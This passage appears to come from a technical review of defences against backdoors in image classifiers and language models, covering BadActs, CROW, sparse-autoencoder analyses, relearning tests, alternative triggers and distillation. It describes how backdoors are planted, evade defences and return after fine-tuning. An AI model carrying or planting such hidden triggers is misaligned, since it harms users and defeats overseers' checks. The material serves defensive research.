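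ETF-FT and Feature Shift Tuning both retrain the features on correctly labelled clean images, which can weaken a backdoor by itself. For Feature Shift Tuning, the runs without the penalty help separate this effect from the penalty's. ETF-FT has no such control, because plain fine-tuning neither replaces nor freezes the final layer. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary random final layer, frozen in the same backdoored networks, and measure within-class variance as well as ASR.

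## Does the idea carry over to language models?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that reduces the variance of a large language model's features across inputs and measures the effect on a backdoor. The closest evidence comes from defences that restrict activations in other ways and studies that identify which features a backdoor uses.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer computes a vector of features, called a hidden state, for every token. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to give every possible next token a probability, adds one token to the text and repeats. A backdoor can therefore change a whole answer instead of one label, for example by making the model refuse harmless requests, write negative reviews or insert a line into a program. The attack success rate (ASR) becomes the share of triggered prompts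 that produce this behaviour, so a person or program has to judge each answer.

### What would the variance compare?

Llama-3-8B computes 4,096 features for each token in each of its 32 layers, or about 2.6 million hidden-state values for a 20-token prompt. Measuring a feature's variance across prompts requires one comparable value from each prompt, but values at the same token position may not be comparable, because the seventh token may be a verb in one prompt and a comma in another.

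One option is to use only the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start its answer. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) do this in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. They pass 200 clean prompts through a model and record the mean and standard deviation of each feature's change from one layer to the next.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) instead average the hidden states of all tokens in a prompt and measure how widely these averages spread across prompts. They also measure the spread of tokens within a prompt. The two measures resemble across-input and within-input variance, but they use an entropy that depends on how evenly the spread is divided among directions, not on its size. Averaging can also hide a trigger. If the trigger raises a feature by 10 at only one of 20 tokens, the average rises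 by 0.5, and the variance this adds across prompts is 400 times smaller than the variance added at that token.

A tester could also compare one word's representations across many contexts, as *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) does. This keeps the word constant, but a rare trigger word may have no clean contexts to compare.

Measuring within-class variance requires classes, so *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) treats each possible next token as a class. The class "dog", for example, contains the hidden states of all contexts that "dog" follows. The paper's models, trained on simple children's stories, had 29,233 classes but at most 1,024 features, too few for the equal angles of neural collapse. The classes also can't all shrink to separate points, because different tokens can follow the same context, which puts identical hidden states in different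 classes. For example, over half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and only about three quarters of these continue with a comma. The paper compares the variance of two classes with the distance between their means, but it divides by the squared distance twice, so tripling every feature would cut the measure to a ninth.

Next-token classes also work poorly for some backdoors. A justified refusal and a triggered one may both begin with "I" and so fall in the same class, and a backdoor that makes reviews negative may not depend on any single token. Tight clustering also does not reliably indicate a strong attack. In the latent-reasoning models of *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, NC1 fell steadily during training while the ASR went up and down.

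### BadActs: an interval for each neuron

Text classifiers avoid most of these problems because they still give each input a single label. *BadActs* defends such classifiers by limiting each neuron to an interval, much as UNIT does for images, but with a floor as well as a ceiling. A neuron's value z becomes

z′ = max(min(z, u), l)

where u and l are the upper and lower limits. The defender uses clean texts to minimise

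L = average squared change in the class scores + λ Σ ‖u − l‖

where the sum runs over the layers and ‖u − l‖ is the length of the vector of interval widths in a layer. The aim is to find the narrowest intervals that keep accuracy above a chosen minimum, for example within 3% of its original value.

BadActs limits variance even on triggered texts the defender has never seen, because values in an interval of width w have a variance of at most w²/4. A variance penalty on clean texts does not guarantee a limit on triggered texts.

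The experiments used BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on four datasets, with 20% of the training texts poisoned. The triggers were rare words such as "cf", a fixed sentence about a 3D movie, a biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure. The table averages the results over the datasets.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Recovery accuracy after | Clean model's accuracy on the same texts |
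|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 9.9% | 88.7% | 93.9% |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0% | 15.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| Biblical style | 90.2% | 35.7% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| Sentence structure | 98.5% | 34.6% | 61.5% | 76.1% |
| Average | 97.2% | 23.9% | 73.7% | 85.1% |

(The sentence-structure average takes an ASR of 48.79% for SST-2, a set of film reviews. The paper prints 51.21% for both ASR and recovery accuracy, but with two classes the two must add up to 100%.)

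The best competing defence, which deletes suspicious words, left an average ASR of 71.2%. Part of the ASR that remained after BadActs was not due to the backdoor, because rewriting a text can change how any model classifies it. On a hate-speech dataset, the ASR for the sentence-structure trigger was 46.3% after BadActs, but a model without a backdoor misclassified 39.7% of the same texts. On SST-2, the figures for the biblical-style trigger were 57.7% and 19.6%, so much of that backdoor probably survived.

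BadActs also includes a detector that counts how many neurons lie within three standard deviations of their clean means. The defence applies the intervals only to texts with an unusually low count. Without the detector, the average ASR was slightly lower, at 22.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.7%.

The researchers also tested an adaptive attack that trains the model to keep triggered activations close to clean ones. On SST-2, recovery accuracy fell from 57.2% to 43.6% for the sentence-structure trigger, but by only 1.4 points for the fixed sentence. The attack greatly reduced the total distance between triggered and clean activations, but some neurons still shifted a long way, which a measure summed over all neurons could miss.

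### CROW: smoother changes between layers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, designed a defence for models that generate text. They found that a trigger made a backdoored Llama-2-7B change its hidden states more abruptly between layers, while a clean model showed little disruption. CROW therefore fine-tunes the model to make these changes smoother. For a text with T tokens, the consistency loss at layer l is

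L⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/T) Σₜ [1 − cos(Hₜ⁽ˡ⁾, Hₜ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)]

where Hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state of token t. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. CROW averages the loss over the layers.

The defender has no triggers, so CROW imitates their effect. It shifts every number in the token vectors that enter the first layer by 0.1, in whichever direction increases the consistency loss. It then trains the model to minimise the ordinary next-token loss plus α times the consistency loss on the shifted input. This takes 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

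CROW reduces variation across layers, not across inputs. Suppose one prompt has the hidden state (1, 0) in two successive layers and another has (0, 1) in both. The consistency loss is zero, although the total across-input variance in each layer is 0.5. If both prompts instead have the state (1, 0) in the first layer and (0, 1) in the second, the loss is 1 and the across-input variance in each layer is zero.

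The table shows the average ASR over five attacks. "Sentiment" backdoors make answers negative, and "refusal" backdoors make the model decline harmless requests.

| Model and backdoor | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 33.15% | 10.17% | 0.52% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 92.09% | 66.41% | 4.72% |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.23% | 30.31% | 2.08% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12% | 62.97% | 7.00% |
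| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53.33% | 42.51% | 1.81% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28% | 78.36% | 1.72% |

CROW did far better than plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples. The ASR was above 5% in four of the 30 individual results, including 25.00% for an attack with a composite trigger on Llama-2-13B, although the paper describes it as consistently below 5%. In another case, raising α by 1 reduced the ASR from 19.63% to below 3%, but a defender who couldn't measure the ASR wouldn't know to do this.

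CROW also left models less helpful than plain fine-tuning did in the sentiment tests. On a ten-point scale, Llama-2-7B scored 2.51 before either treatment, 3.77 after CROW and 5.27 after fine-tuning. In a 2026 comparison of defences, Min, Pham and Sun, who had all worked on CROW, list "frequent output incoherence" among its drawbacks.

Varying α should show whether smoothness itself weakens the backdoor. In CodeLlama-7B, with a backdoor that inserts a line of code, raising α from 0.5 to 5.5 lowered the ASR from 4.35% to 0.87%. But fine-tuning alone lowered it from 63.41% to 3.07%, so this experiment provides little evidence about harder cases.

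The theoretical argument also has a gap. A layer that changes its input only slightly can still greatly amplify a small disturbance, although Min, Pham and colleagues reason that it can't. For example, the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 11, so it can enlarge a tiny disturbance elevenfold. Training on shifted inputs may reduce such amplification near the clean examples, but a trigger could lie elsewhere.

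In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) retested CROW on Llama-3.1-8B. With CROW applied, the average ASR was about 16% for dirty-label attacks, in which the poisoned examples have false labels, but about 90% for clean-label attacks. Another defence, RepGuard, showed the opposite pattern, with 91.7% for dirty-label attacks and 30.6% for clean-label ones. The comparison lists the same undefended ASRs for three different models, which conflicts with the paper's other tables. For one clean-label attack on Llama, the undefended ASR is 74.3% in one table and 62.5% in another. Errors of this size are too small to explain the gap between 16% and 90%.

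### Four kinds of backdoor feature

To explain the contrast, Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the hidden state r into a long list of feature activations zᵢ, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original:

r ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ

Here b is a constant vector and wᵢ is feature i's direction in the hidden state. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and the larger dictionary is meant to separate them. The dictionary for Gemma-2-9B had about 131,000 features.

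The researchers ran clean and triggered texts through a clean and a poisoned model. They sorted the features that contributed most to the shift towards the attacker's label into four types. The table shows their example of each type. The values in its last column come from applying the mixture formula to the poisoned model's averages, with the trigger in 10% of the texts.

| Type | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, triggered text | Poisoned model, clean text | Poisoned model, triggered text | Variance added by the trigger |
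|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 16.9 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 52.7 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.01 |

Interaction features respond only when the poisoned model sees the trigger. Suppressed features contribute to the normal task until the trigger silences them. Mixed features contribute to both the normal task and the backdoor. Poisoning changes weight-modified features even on clean text. Across three models and three datasets, interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings (47% of the total), and mixed features were the largest in all 27 clean-label settings (46%). This is consistent with CROW's failure on clean-label attacks, although the researchers did not measure CROW's effect on each type.

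They then tested whether resetting features stops the attacks. For each feature, they computed

sᵢ = |mean on the inputs to protect − mean on clean inputs| / (standard deviation on clean inputs + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They replaced the highest-scoring features' activations with values from a reference model, a step called clamping, and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. With the original pretrained model as the reference, the ASR was at most 15.2% on two text-classification datasets and at most 28.2% on a safety dataset. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, it never exceeded 15.4%. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than three points with the first reference and hardly at all with the second.

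The second reference is less useful in practice, because a defender who has a clean model for the task could use that model instead. The researchers also report the lowest attack success rate they reached with little loss of accuracy, but a defender would need triggered inputs to choose settings this way. If only 1% of the inputs being protected carried the trigger, the shift in the mean would be 1% as large as if all of them did, and the score might miss the right features. Most of the tasks were close to classification, so the results may not extend to long answers.

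In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found more overlap between backdoors. They compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and identified five features that shifted strongly in at least two of three backdoors. They then tested suppressing each feature against four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the ASR by 96% for a sentiment backdoor and 79% for one that gave harmful advice, but by only 44% for a refusal backdoor. Suppressing another stopped the refusal backdoor completely but had no effect on the sentiment one. When the attacker had planted the sentiment backdoor by editing weights, suppressing any one feature reduced the ASR by at most 42%. Some features are therefore shared, but a defender would still need to suppress different ones for different attacks.

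### Could one variance penalty reach all four?

Judging by the example features, the idea probably doesn't carry over to language models. The interaction feature is almost inactive on clean texts, so if the defender has only those, a penalty has little to reduce. The suppressed and mixed features are active on clean texts, but there they contribute to the model's normal behavior.

Adding triggered texts to the sample would expose three of the four types of feature, but a variance penalty could still change them in the wrong way. It could remove the suppressed feature's variance by silencing the feature on clean texts too, which would make the damage permanent, whereas clamping restores the feature's normal value. The mixed feature adds the most variance, but shrinking it also weakens performance on the normal task. The weight-modified feature has almost the same average activation with and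 without the trigger, so only a comparison with a clean model reveals the change.

Backdoors that an attacker plants during pretraining can also be entangled with normal behaviour. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied triggers that make a model switch language. They identified the ten attention heads (units that pass information between tokens) most important for the trigger and the ten most important for the output language. The overlap they report corresponds to three to six shared heads. Penalizing variation in those heads would also affect the model's ability to choose a language.

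Min, Pham and Sun argue that the clearest signs of an attack lie in the features that vary least across clean prompts. If they are right, a penalty on total variance would also concentrate on the wrong features. Their detector divides each feature's deviation by that feature's standard deviation on clean prompts, which gives low-variance features more weight. It blocks suspicious prompts instead of repairing the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it missed 0.9% of triggered prompts on average, but it also blocked 15.2% of clean ones.

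Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, came closer to editing variance directly. They replaced parts of a model with simpler matrices built from the principal components of those parts' activations. The replacements could remove a backdoor, but they could also insert or modify one, so restricting a model to a few directions of variation doesn't make it safe.

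A direct test could reuse CROW's procedure, with the same clean examples, learning rate and number of steps, but replace the consistency loss with a penalty on variance across prompts at the last token. The test should include clean-label attacks, because CROW did badly against them in a way that could not be predicted from its original results.

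## If the attack success rate falls, is the backdoor gone?

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that a defence has suppressed the tested trigger, but not that it has removed the backdoor. The ASR may be different with another trigger or slightly different weights.

In the two-feature network, c separates the classes and b detects the trigger. If a defence reduces the final weight on b from 1 to 0.2, the trigger still raises b by 6 but adds only 1.2 to the score. A typical triggered image then scores −0.8, and the ASR is about 5%. A trigger twice as strong would add 2.4 and raise the ASR to about 79%, as would the original trigger if later training doubled the weight to 0.4. A network that never had the backdoor has no trigger detector to amplify, so an attacker would have to train one from scratch.

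### Backdoors that return after further training

In a 2024 study of superficial safety, Min and colleagues trained defended image classifiers for five more epochs on 1,000 images, nearly all of them clean. The number of triggered images was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. The attack success rate rose quickly for every practical defence they tried. The average recovery was about 82% for ANP, which removes neurons that are sensitive to small disturbances, and about 85% for the team's own Feature Shift Tuning.

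Networks that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training. Any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples, but there were too few here to plant a new one. The defended networks must therefore have kept something that made relearning easy.

The ASR also stayed low after "exact purification", which fine-tunes the network on images that carry the real trigger and their correct labels. Defenders rarely have such images, but the result shows that fine-tuning can remove a backdoor more thoroughly than the practical defences did. To explain the difference, Min and colleagues examined the straight line in weight space between each backdoored network and its defended version. Exact purification had moved the weights further from the high-ASR region than the practical defences had. In the two-feature network, this would be like reducing the weight on b to 0 or below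 instead of stopping at 0.2. Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), uses reconstructed triggers and computes its updates at points along this line, which pushes the weights further from the high-ASR region.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the remains of a backdoor in the features. They selected the neurons that responded most to the trigger and compared their activations on triggered images in different networks. Their backdoor existence coefficient is

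BEC = average over layers of (S_D − S_C)/(1 − S_C)

where S_D is the similarity between the defended and the backdoored network, and S_C is the similarity between a clean and the backdoored network. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. It stayed high after several defences that had brought the ASR close to zero, and small changes to the original trigger could make the attacks work again.

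The coefficient may overstate how much of the backdoor remains. A defended network inherits most of its weights from the backdoored one, while the clean network comes from a separate training run, so some of the similarity may be unrelated to the trigger. Calculating the coefficient after exact purification would show how much of the similarity is unrelated. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, also ignores overall scale. If a defence halved every feature value, the variance would fall by three quarters, but the coefficient would still be 1.

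Later work has mostly confirmed that backdoors can return. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) repeated the relearning test on a vision transformer, and every earlier defence except PAM failed. PAM worked against BadNets and two other attacks but not reliably against Refool, SIG or Narcissus, and it reduced clean accuracy somewhat. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, kept the ASR low throughout, including under adaptive attacks.

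*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports similar results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that produces text about images. After two pruning defences, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify, which removes particular directions from the weights. The comparison includes an undefended model but no clean one, so it doesn't show how close OrthoPurify came to removing the backdoor completely.

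A backdoor can return without poisoned examples. Iwahana and colleagues pruned the neurons that their method linked to the trigger, then fine-tuned the networks on clean images to recover accuracy.

| Dataset and attack | ASR after pruning | ASR after pruning and clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, BadNets | 0.30% | 98.81% |
| GTSRB, Trojan | 45.74% | 99.20% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 37.74% | 100.00% |
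| CIFAR-10, Lira | 87.60% | 26.02% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Lira | 68.37% | 0.15% |

Fine-tuning probably strengthened the remaining neurons to compensate for the lost ones, and in some networks these still carried part of the trigger's signal. In other networks, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor further. The result in the first row is the most worrying for a defender because the backdoor seemed almost completely gone, then returned during routine fine-tuning.

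### Alternative triggers

A different trigger may still activate the backdoor, even if the user never retrains the network. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that many patterns can activate the same backdoor because the network maps them to the same region of feature space. They tested four attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, using ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

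They first estimated a backdoor direction. They took images that the network classified correctly, added the trigger to each, and computed the mean feature vector with the trigger (μ_trig) and without it (μ_clean). The direction is the difference between the means, scaled to length 1:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean)/‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

This direction is the average change that the trigger causes in the network's features, scaled to length 1. The 512 features came from the layer just before the final one.

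To check the direction d, the researchers moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the trigger's full shift, and to nearly 100% after the full shift. Moving features along d is therefore enough to produce the attacker's label, at least in the one BadNets network used for this check.

They then searched for a small change to each image that would both produce the target class and move the features along d. These changes are the alternative triggers, and they differ from image to image. On undefended ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, the triggers succeeded on 92% to 100% of images. The next table shows the results for the same kind of network after two defences: neural attention distillation (NAD), and BAN, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons.

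| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Clean networks in this study also had an ASR of about 10%, probably because the researchers counted the tenth of the images that already belong to the target class. The original triggers had therefore lost nearly all their effect, except for Input-Aware after BAN. The alternative triggers still worked on most images, though less often than the "over 90%" stated in the paper's introduction.

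It is less clear that they worked through the backdoor. Attackers can mislead ordinary networks with small, optimised changes, and Abad and colleagues tested their clean networks only with the original triggers. In the undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks, a search for the target class that did not use d succeeded on 94% to 100% of images when allowed the largest changes. Min and colleagues' own attack, which added small changes to triggered images, at first fooled clean networks too, and they had to add a penalty to prevent this.

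Finding that an alternative trigger follows d doesn't settle the question either. A successful trigger moves images towards the target class, so d may largely coincide with the direction in which genuine members of that class differ from other images. If so, the alternative trigger may just make an image look like the target class, which could also work on a clean network.

The researchers also fine-tuned backdoored networks on images with the real trigger and correct labels, which is essentially exact purification. The original trigger stopped working in most cases, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective. Min and colleagues had found that networks treated this way did not easily relearn the backdoor. Either exact purification leaves something behind that the relearning test doesn't detect, or the alternative triggers exploit a weakness that clean networks share. Running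 the same search on clean networks, with the same limit on the size of the change, would help show which explanation is right.

### A direction with almost no variance

Whatever the clean networks would show, the idea of a backdoor direction exposes a gap in variance-based defences. Two separate quantities determine how dangerous a direction d is and how visible it is:

effect on the target score of moving a distance a along d = a(w·d)

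variance of clean images along d = dᵀSd

Here w is the final layer's weight vector for the target class, and S is the covariance matrix of the features on clean images. Since w depends on the weights and S on the data, w·d can be large while dᵀSd is close to zero.

Abad and colleagues suggest that this is what happens after a defence. In their account, the features of clean images outside the target class vary little along d, and the trigger shifts them all in that direction. A defence reduces the shift caused by the original trigger, but the features still vary little along d and w still points along d. A different pattern that shifts the features far enough therefore reaches the target class. This is their interpretation, and they do not report the variance along d.

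Suppose a defence changes the earlier layers of the two-feature network so that the original trigger raises b by 1 instead of 6, but another pattern still raises b by 6. A typical image with the original trigger then scores −1, and that trigger's ASR is about 2.5%. A typical image with the other pattern scores 4. The variance of b on clean images is 0.01 before and after the defence, so measuring it would not show that the original trigger has weakened or that the other pattern is still dangerous.

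Training on clean images may also leave the final weight on b almost unchanged. For each image, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to this weight is

(p − y) × b

where p is the predicted probability of the target class and y is 1 for images of that class and 0 for the others. If b is zero on every clean image, the gradient is zero too. A penalty on feature variance cannot change the weight directly, because the final weights play no part in computing the features. Ordinary weight decay would shrink it slowly.

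The argument changes if the sample includes the target class and d points towards it. With ten equally common classes, and target images a distance r from the rest along d, the gap alone contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × r² = 0.09r² to the variance. A penalty could reduce this term only by bringing the target class closer to the others, which would weaken the signal the network needs to recognise it.

### Training against the shift itself

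A defender can get around the missing variance by creating the shift artificially, as Iwahana and colleagues do in the defence introduced earlier. For each class k, it finds a vector s that stands in for the "trigger-activated changes", the shift that the real trigger would cause in the last-layer features:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

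Here x̂ᵢ is the feature vector of image i and w_j is the weight vector of class j. The defender takes the class with an unusually short s as the suspected target and fine-tunes the network to minimise

L = cross-entropy on x̂ᵢ + β × cross-entropy on (x̂ᵢ + s)

with the correct label in both terms.

In the two-feature network, the smallest change that brings a typical image of the other class to the boundary raises b by 1 and lowers c by 1. The real trigger raises b by 6 and leaves c unchanged, so the reconstruction is only partly right. It is still useful because it sets b to 1 in the second term of the loss, which makes the gradient (p − y) × b nonzero. Training can therefore reduce the weight on b even though b never varies on clean images.

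Besides the CIFAR-10 results with a ResNet-18 given earlier, the averages over the same six attacks were:

| Dataset and network | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.54% | 1.73% | 92.20% | 89.40% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.95% | 2.39% | 94.23% | 93.94% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.82% | 0.41% | 62.16% | 58.88% |

SAU, which trains on generated stand-ins for triggered images, had a lower attack success rate (ASR) on GTSRB, at 0.09%, but its accuracy was about one point lower. The weakest CIFAR-10 result with a ResNet-18 was against BadNets, where the ASR was 10.88%. More clean data didn't help there. The ASR was 3.53% with 1% of the training images and 14.18% with 10%. On GTSRB, using only 1% of the images lowered accuracy to 70.17%.

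Finding the right class mattered less than the method's design suggests. When the researchers used the vector of a random class at each training step, the average attack success rate was still between 3.9% and 4.7% on the three datasets, although accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the network tolerate shifts in general.

A defender would also have to choose β and the cut-off for a suspiciously short vector. The researchers set β to 0.5, 2.0 and 0.1 on the three datasets after looking at both accuracy and ASR, but a defender without the trigger can't measure the ASR. With the CIFAR-10 cut-off, they would have flagged their clean Tiny ImageNet network as backdoored. They assume a single target class and did not test an adaptive attack, alternative triggers or relearning. The low ASRs show that a defence can target the trigger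 shift directly, but the researchers did not measure feature variance, so these results don't show how such a defence affects it.

### What distillation erases and what it passes on

Distillation on clean images is another test of whether a backdoor is gone. Lee and colleagues found that four common backdoors did not transfer to the student models, but one they built from patterns in clean images did, with an ASR of 95% to 99%. That backdoor disappeared when the distillation images included none from the target class. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in language models. The student's ASR was below 6% for existing backdoors but reached about 60% for one designed to survive distillation.

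These results suggest a dilemma for a variance-based defence. Distillation already removes the backdoors that produce little variance on clean data, and the backdoors that survive share their activity with normal features.

In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built teacher models that classified triggered images correctly but whose students had a working backdoor. A defender who checked only the teacher's ASR would miss it, and would still need to test the student after lowering the teacher's feature variance.

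Other backdoors that survive distillation are easy to erase beforehand, as Wang and Zhao did by cleaning their teachers with NAD. A variance-based defence would have to do better than NAD to justify the extra step. The alternative triggers that still worked after NAD are a reason for caution, but NAD in that experiment used a teacher trained on the whole clean dataset. A defender with that much clean data could use the clean teacher instead.

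None of these four distillation studies tested a variance-based defence, and nobody appears to have published a relearning test or a search for alternative triggers on student models trained with RobustKD.

### A stronger test

The best standard for judging whether a variance-based defence has removed a backdoor is a clean network put through the same defence and the same tests. If the previously backdoored network relearns the trigger as slowly as the clean one learns it, and is no easier to mislead, there is good reason to think the backdoor is gone.

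1. **Train several networks for each attack.** The attacks should include patches, blended and image-specific triggers, clean-label poisoning, and an attack that keeps triggered features close to clean ones, since UNIT did worst against one of these (Adap-Blend). Each needs several random seeds, with clean networks for comparison. Even if a defence succeeds in all of five independent runs, a true failure rate of up to 45% is still compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten successes lower the limit to 26%. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) repeated its repairs with three seeds and found that the ASR typically varied by only about one point between them. The remaining backdoors were concentrated in particular settings, so the results should list each setting as well as the average.

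2. **Compare the penalty with fair controls.** Plain fine-tuning and the constant-variance control described earlier should use the same clean images and number of steps. The choice of images can change the result. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, ran each experiment five times with different kinds of clean data. Images from the network's own training set preserved accuracy best but sometimes left the backdoor in place. New, synthetic or altered images could weaken it further, but they often reduced accuracy and made the ASR less predictable. The tester should choose all settings without looking at the ASR, as a real defender would have to.

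3. **Measure more than the ASR.** The results should include recovery accuracy and the clean accuracy of each class, since an overall figure can hide the kind of damage that Song and colleagues found.

4. **Try triggers that played no part in the defence.** Simple variants could change the original trigger's size, position or opacity. A search for alternative triggers is a harder test, but it needs the same search on clean networks, with the same limit on the size of the change.

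5. **Train the defended network further.** The first round should use only clean images, because this alone revived some backdoors after pruning. Later rounds can add increasing numbers of poisoned examples, from about 10 to 500. Clean networks should go through every round, since they too will eventually learn the trigger.

6. **Let the attacker prepare for the defence.** The attacker should train the backdoor with the complete defence in place, not just for low variance as in RobustKD's adaptive test.

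7. **Report feature variance before and after the defence.** The tester should measure it at every layer the defence changes, on the same images with and without the trigger, and name the formula. Raw variance depends on scale, so the tester also needs the variance along the trigger direction as a share of the total. A further useful number is the amount the trigger adds to the target score, divided by the amount needed to change a typical image's class. In the original two-feature network this is 6/2 = 3, and the attack on a typical image fails once it drops below 1. If the variance falls but this ratio doesn't, the defence has compressed the features without weakening the trigger.
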